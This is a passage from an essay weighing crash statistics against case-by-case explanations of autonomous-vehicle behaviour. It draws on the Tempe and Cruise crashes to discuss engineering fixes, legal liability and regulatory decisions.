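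The case for explanation is strongest when engineers need to make repairs. A rising crash rate shows that something is wrong but not what to change. After the Tempe crash, engineers could use Uber's trace to identify particular rules to rewrite, whereas a crash rate based on a single death would have given them almost no guidance. Advocates of statistical evidence can fairly reply that engineers can fix common faults by trying a change and measuring the result, as they do with much other software. But for a fault that appears once in 50 million miles, measuring the result would take years, and more people would be hurt or killed in the meantime.

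After a crash, someone has to decide whether the manufacturer, the scooter rider or the supplier of a camera should pay, and a crash rate cannot show who caused that particular collision. A legal system can make this question less urgent for the injured person by having the insurer pay first, as Britain does. That does not remove the need for an explanation in a criminal case, where a prosecutor who wants to show that a manager ignored a known fault has to show what the fault was and that it contributed to the crash.

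The two sides are partly answering different questions. Crash rates are the better evidence on whether a fleet should be on the road, and a regulator who rejected a much safer fleet because its network was opaque would be making a mistake. But crash rates are poor evidence on why a particular car acted as it did, and the explanation needed for that is fairly modest. Investigators of the Cruise crash needed to know that the software had mistaken one kind of collision for another and that the car had moved again after it stopped, but they did not need to know the role of every number in a network.
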